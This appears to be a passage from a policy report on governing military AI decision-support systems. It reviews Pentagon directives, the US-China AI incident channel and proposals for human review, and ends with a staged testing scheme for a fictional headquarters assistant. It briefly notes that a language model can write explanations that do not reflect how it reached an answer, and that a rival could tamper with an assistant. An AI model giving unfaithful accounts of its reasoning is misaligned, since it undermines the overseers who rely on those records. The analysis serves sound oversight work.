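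This counts against the idea that a rival's AI by itself makes war much more likely. But survey respondents have plenty of time and know for certain whether a machine was involved, while a duty officer who sees a missile launch doesn't know who ordered it or whether anyone did. The respondents were also American, so their views don't show how officers in Beijing would react to American AI. Simulations in which language models play leaders can't show this either, because they don't measure how people respond.

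None of this research covers an AI assistant in a headquarters. The calming effect that Lin-Greenberg found depends on having no crew aboard, and replacing three analysts doesn't take any sailors off the ships. On the night of the collision, Strait Command has people in the water, so it faces the pressure to retaliate that drones remove. Its staff also works at the faster speed that worried RAND's players.

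### When uncrewed craft meet

Peacetime encounters with uncrewed craft have so far ended fairly quietly. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider near the Philippines and returned it five days later. Iranian ships seized American sail-powered drones in 2022 and gave them back. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. Nobody retaliated with force in these cases, but each time people were in control on at least one side and could stop.

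*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) warns that encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles could escalate without anyone intending it. Rules that are sensible separately can combine badly, as happened on Amazon in 2011. One seller's software priced a biology book at about 1.27 times a competitor's price, while the competitor's software set its price just below the first seller's. Each round raised the prices by about 27 percent, and the book reached more than $23 million before anyone noticed. Two patrol craft could get into a similar loop if one moves closer to identify any vessel that speeds up, and the other speeds up whenever a vessel comes closer.

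Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), propose an agreement on autonomous incidents modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The two countries' navies had harassed each other for years, with collisions and mock attacks. Under the agreement, ships and aircraft stopped simulating attacks on the other side's vessels, kept clear of its formations, signalled their manoeuvres and gave notice of dangerous exercises. Naval officers met every year to discuss complaints. The two sides limited behaviour that each could observe, and neither had to reduce its fleet.

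A version for autonomous craft could follow the same principle. The craft could identify themselves by light or radio and keep a minimum distance from other vessels. Each state could name an officer who can order its craft to stop, and it could accept responsibility for what they do, intended or not. The other navy could see whether a craft kept its distance, so inspectors would not have to read any code.

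But a captain who has promised to keep 500 metres away can judge when a storm or a rescue justifies coming closer, and software may not be able to. An update could also suddenly change how a craft behaves. If a craft announces that it has no crew, the other side knows it can seize it without hurting anyone. And the 1972 agreement did not stop governments that wanted a confrontation, as when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988.

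An agreement of this kind could not cover an AI assistant that drafts assessments, because its work happens indoors, where rivals cannot observe it. Rivals could at most agree on how to warn each other when software causes an incident.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced on 25 and 26 September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, that they had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese government calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange is due by November. Both governments' statements appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

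The announcement of the US-China channel for AI incidents left out most of what a duty officer would need to know. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no date for opening the channel. Neither government has said which incidents it covers or what information they will share.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mostly with runaway AI agents and cyberattacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a notice. He said that each government first needs its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments must agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague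 Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

The channel was still incomplete on 11 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrases Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue existed and that the two countries "are establishing" the channel. He also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

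Even a finished channel would have limited use during a naval crisis. A staff can report an AI incident only after realising that AI caused it. At Minab the possible role of software was still in dispute months later, but Strait Command has fifty minutes. The other side also has to answer and believe what it hears. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

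Officials who have already used the channel between the two governments for small incidents would know whom to call and how such a call usually sounds. If a patrol craft lost contact with its operators, they could warn the other side before the craft came near anyone's ships. But they would need to have used the channel during calm periods, when software accidents are embarrassing and neither government has much reason to admit them.

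## Rules and tests for using AI before it is trusted

If Strait Command were an American headquarters, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons would not apply to its assistant, because the assistant fires no weapons. Nobody would have needed approval under that policy to move it from drafting orders to estimating what a rival's warships will do next. Other rules partly cover such software, but most are either non-binding or don't distinguish routine use from use in a crisis.

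### What present rules cover

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to design these weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to test them under realistic conditions. Some kinds also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, so it may be easiest to skip in a crisis.

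Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits. The revision also left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, according to the Arms Control Association.

The directive may soon change. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

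In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that officials left decision support out of the directive because they assumed such systems preserve human judgment. A person still authorises the strike, but the software has already selected which options that person sees. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship fits their argument. The chatbot controlled no weapon, but commanders had aircraft in the air because of what it wrote. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the same gap when he asked Hegseth in a letter how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' targeting recommendations.

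The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support and even payroll software as well as weapons. States that endorse it agree to give military AI well-defined uses, test it throughout its life, train staff to understand its limits and keep the ability to switch it off. These commitments are not legally binding. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

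The United Kingdom has a stricter document, Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It sets mandatory policy for AI across British defence, including office software, and requires major defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI. Units may still lack practical instructions. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine on AI targeting does not yet include any.

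Congress has addressed only parts of the problem. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act states that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a team created under the 2026 act will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models across the Pentagon.

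A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act would go further, writing the directive's review process into law and requiring records of how a system selected its targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and order a study of whether AI use erodes essential military skills. The House version is more limited and defers more to the Pentagon. Congress had passed neither by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after elections that will give Democrats control of both chambers.

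The rule closest to what Strait Command needs covers software development. Under an instruction in force since 8 September, Pentagon developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve AI changes to anything critical for safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Under the same rule, intelligence staffs would have had to treat the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship's cargo as unverified until somebody checked it. An analyst could still have missed the error, but would have had a clear duty to look for it.

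| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it address the move from routine to crisis tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Department of Defense, which can rewrite it | No, because it leaves out decision support |
| Political Declaration | Nobody legally; endorsing states make a political promise | Only indirectly, by asking for well-defined uses |
| JSP 936 | British defence, as policy and not as law | Only indirectly, through checks over a system's whole life |
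| US defence acts, 2024 to 2026 | The Pentagon, by law | Only for nuclear weapons, as a statement of policy |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Nobody unless Congress passes it | Mainly for weapons |
| Pentagon software instruction | Pentagon teams that write software with AI | Partly, because riskier changes need a person's approval |

### Approval as an obstacle

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make approvals faster. Hegseth's January memorandum listed testing among the areas to clear of "blockers", and on 28 September he signed a more detailed order about defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the order requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If tests suggest that the risk is low or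 manageable, officials are to issue an interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. If an office doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's staff.

A spokesperson defended the order by arguing that drone threats develop too quickly for the military to tolerate slow approvals (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth made the same case more generally on 30 September, telling troops that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

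This is a serious defence of the policy, because a base that waits a year for permission to jam drones is exposed to them for that year. An approval process that counts only the harm done by new equipment misses this harm. The order also keeps safety and legal reviews, and it stops the services from repeating a safety review only when the system, its configuration and its use are the same and no material change has created a new risk. That is sensible for a jammer, since a second service would learn little by testing it again in its own laboratory.

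The order applies only to counter-drone systems. If officials extended its logic to language models, the effect would depend largely on what they counted as the same use. An official could reasonably describe Strait Command's assistant as doing one job all year, summarising reports of ship movements. On that description, its approval from January would still have covered the night of the collision, when the events were unfamiliar and a minister was waiting. The order also makes refusing more work, because an official who refuses must write an explanation for the task force.

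Testing could be fast with enough testers. But Liang reports that the administration's latest budget request would cut funding for the Pentagon's operational test office by two-thirds, on top of the 2025 staff cuts. The Senate draft would give the office more work. With fewer testers, each test takes longer to arrange, and commanders have a stronger reason to see testing as a barrier.

Official doctrine is moving in the same direction. In April the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that future wars may require fully autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both could be accurate, because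 the chapter concerns the future and the official was describing the present. The guidance requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for relying on AI alone but doesn't supply them.

### Extending the weapons rules to decision support

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to cover decision support. For each attack in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, one named person in the chain of command would be accountable. People would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. Lawyers would review the software as they review weapons, and the system would keep a readable record of its reasoning. CSIS similarly proposes treating the software that links sensors to shooters as a weapon system in its own right.

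The plan would close a gap, but careful review takes many people. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first weeks of the war with Iran. If targeting had six stages and reviewing a target took ten minutes at each stage, 340 targets would take 340 hours of review a day, or the work of about 29 people on 12-hour shifts. A large command could find that many reviewers, but it would be more likely to do so if the rule required it, since Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk to one person. If the command kept the rule without assigning enough people, each reviewer would approve targets in seconds and sign that the review had been careful.

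The record of reasoning may also mislead, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore ask for records that are faithful as well as readable, though nobody can yet guarantee faithfulness.

The bigger problem for Strait Command is that these rules would apply only when software recommends a target or a strike. They would not cover the assistant's statement that three warships are probably on an exercise, even though that statement could determine whether the minister sends destroyers. A rule broad enough to cover it would also cover thousands of harmless summaries, and commanders would have good reason to object to putting them all through a weapons review.

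### Five seconds before a lethal decision

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that Congress require giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the delay if a mission required it, provided they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. The group wants human approval to be the default, so that anyone who wants to remove it has to justify doing so.

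The group chose five seconds because research suggests that people understand almost nothing about a situation in less than three seconds, and that extra time helps less after about seven. Part of this evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and an operator deciding whether a dot on a screen is a missile has a harder task. The group calls five seconds a minimum that guarantees nothing without training and a well-designed display.

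The Patriot shootdowns show how little a five-second minimum decision time can achieve. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that the crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that they had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, they had twelve times the proposed minimum and still killed two friendly airmen. In the F/A-18 case, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready didn't know that the order would start an engagement. Five seconds would have helped him only if the system had also shown that it was about to fire.

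Waivers would also weaken the rule when it mattered most, because commanders would be most likely to ask for them in a crisis. The rule would not help with advice either. The minister in the Strait Command story has fifty minutes, 600 times the proposed minimum, but everything he reads in that time may come from one model.

The group's other proposal would help him more. Before signing a contract, the Pentagon would require a supplier to document how it tested a system, what data it used, how the system fails and which uses it is not certified for. That document for Strait Command's assistant might have stated that nobody had tested whether the assistant could tell an exercise from an attack. But certification takes time, and if the supplier replaces January's model in November, the document no longer describes the model in use.

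### Incident reports and responsible-AI officers

Armed forces already investigate aircraft accidents and training injuries, including many in which nobody died. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* proposes treating AI errors the same way. Each unit would have a responsible-AI officer who teaches colleagues about the system, records its flaws and users' mistakes, and reports incidents to a higher authority. The Senate draft would create a central place to collect such reports, including reports of near misses.

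This is probably the cheapest of the three proposals. It also suits routine use best, because most headquarters will never have an AI disaster of their own to learn from. If the analyst's headquarters had reported the mistake about the Chinese ship, staffs everywhere could have learned within days that putting a chatbot's answer into the standard format can hide where it came from.

Error reporting is limited because people report only what they notice, and only if it is safe to do so. An analyst who missed an error has a reason to keep quiet about it, as does a commander whose programme depends on good usage figures. Aviation authorities partly address this by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. Even with that protection, the reports would not give a failure rate, because nobody would know how many errors went unnoticed. A unit that files more reports than another might have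 a worse AI assistant, or its staff might be more honest.

In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI, including oversight, testing and monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service. The division that teaches the principles had permission to hire ten people and had filled three posts by February.

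Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. As the director of the review pointed out, the memo was not an order. An order might have worked better. Still, a department that has filled three of ten central posts would struggle to put a capable officer in every unit, and would probably give the title to someone who already has another job.

### A staged scheme for Strait Command

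None of these proposals would have stopped Strait Command from drifting towards the night of the collision. The four-step scheme below illustrates rules that might have. No armed force has tested it, and another author could reasonably choose different numbers.

The headquarters sorts tasks by what an error would do. It asks whether staff could undo the error before it does harm, and whether they have time to check the work before anyone acts on it.

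| Class | Undo errors? Time to check? | Example | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Fuel tables in a quiet month | Produce the work, while staff check samples |
| 2 | Only one | Morning summary on an ordinary day | Write a draft, which a named analyst compares with the source reports |
| 3 | Neither | Estimate of why three warships left port tonight | Find and sort reports, while analysts write the estimate |

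A task's class can change from day to day. The morning summary is in class 2 for most of the year and moves to class 3 when the minister is waiting for it. Somebody has to decide on each move and put their name to it, which addresses the gradual slide from harmless tasks to serious ones. The rule doesn't address pressure on the person who decides. A commander who wants to free up three analysts can convince himself that the summary belongs in class 1. Errors can also carry over from one class to another, as when an unchecked fuel table becomes part of the advice to the minister.

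**The assistant gets more freedom only after testing.** For class 1, staff check 300 outputs and must find no serious error, which by the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1 percent. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours. For class 2, the headquarters also tests its analysts by planting 20 errors in drafts over three months, and they must catch at least 18. A staff that catches 70 percent of errors would have a 4 percent chance of passing, compared with 92 percent for a staff that catches 95 percent. The software also records whether analysts open the source reports, because they can sign a draft without checking it.

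No amount of office work counts as evidence for class 3. The headquarters can test the assistant on old crises and in unannounced exercises, but it probably could not run more than 20 of these tests a year. An assistant that answered all 20 correctly could still have a failure rate of 14 percent. Under this scheme, analysts working in class 3 therefore always write their own estimate before opening the assistant's. If the two differ, the minister sees both.

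These tests prevent a staff from mistaking a year of unexamined work for a good record. They can't reveal errors nobody thought to plant or a deception a rival is saving for a real crisis. Analysts can also open a report without reading it.

**Every replacement model must be tested.** The supplier must announce each replacement in advance and keep the old model running for two weeks. Meanwhile, the new model reworks the 300 saved outputs and writes its own daily summaries alongside the old model's. Until it passes, analysts check everything it produces, and nobody uses it in class 3. These rules address the problem at Strait Command, where officers trusted a new model because they had trusted the one it replaced.

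A headquarters that took a new model every month would spend 14 of every 30 days under these restrictions. One that changed models twice a year would spend only about 8 percent of its time under them, but its models would often be out of date, and an American headquarters would miss Hegseth's 30-day target. The test also treats each new model as unproven, but officers would keep the habits they formed with the old one. According to CSET, Tesla responded in 2023 to crashes in which drivers had relied too much on its driver-assistance software by sending two million cars an update with more warnings. The update included no training, and drivers could easily ignore the written summary. An email about November's new model would probably work no better, so officers should see examples of what it gets wrong that the old one got right.

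**The commander should decide in advance which uses of AI continue in a crisis.** In a quiet month, the commander signs a list of what will continue and what will change. AI still handles fuel tables, translation and the sorting of reports. It leaves the incident report's box for the other side's next move blank for an analyst to fill in. AI agents lose permission to send anything outside the headquarters, and the three former analysts are on call. The list takes effect when ships collide, people die or a rival's warships leave port without notice. The commander can override any part of it in writing.

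With such a list, officers don't have to invent arrangements under pressure, as commanders did when they put the Patriot launchers on standby. The list should also cover what to do if they discover during a crisis that someone has tampered with the assistant. CSET warns that leaders who learn this might also doubt their other systems and decide to strike while they still can. If they already know which sources never pass through the assistant, they can rely on those instead. The list helps less in a crisis that builds over weeks without any event that triggers it. It only works if the staff have practised it, including in exercises without AI.

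The model had been in place for about a month on the night of the collision, so under the scheme it would either have passed its tests or still been under restrictions. The collision would have moved the estimate into class 3, and four analysts would have gone to the source reports. The full summary takes 16 hours of work, and in fifty minutes the four could have done only 200 minutes of it, or about a fifth.

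They would have to know which fifth to read. If the officer who wrote the list in March put reports from the rival's port at the top, they would soon find out whether the tugs had sailed with the warships. If that officer never thought of tugs, they might read for the whole fifty minutes without finding out.
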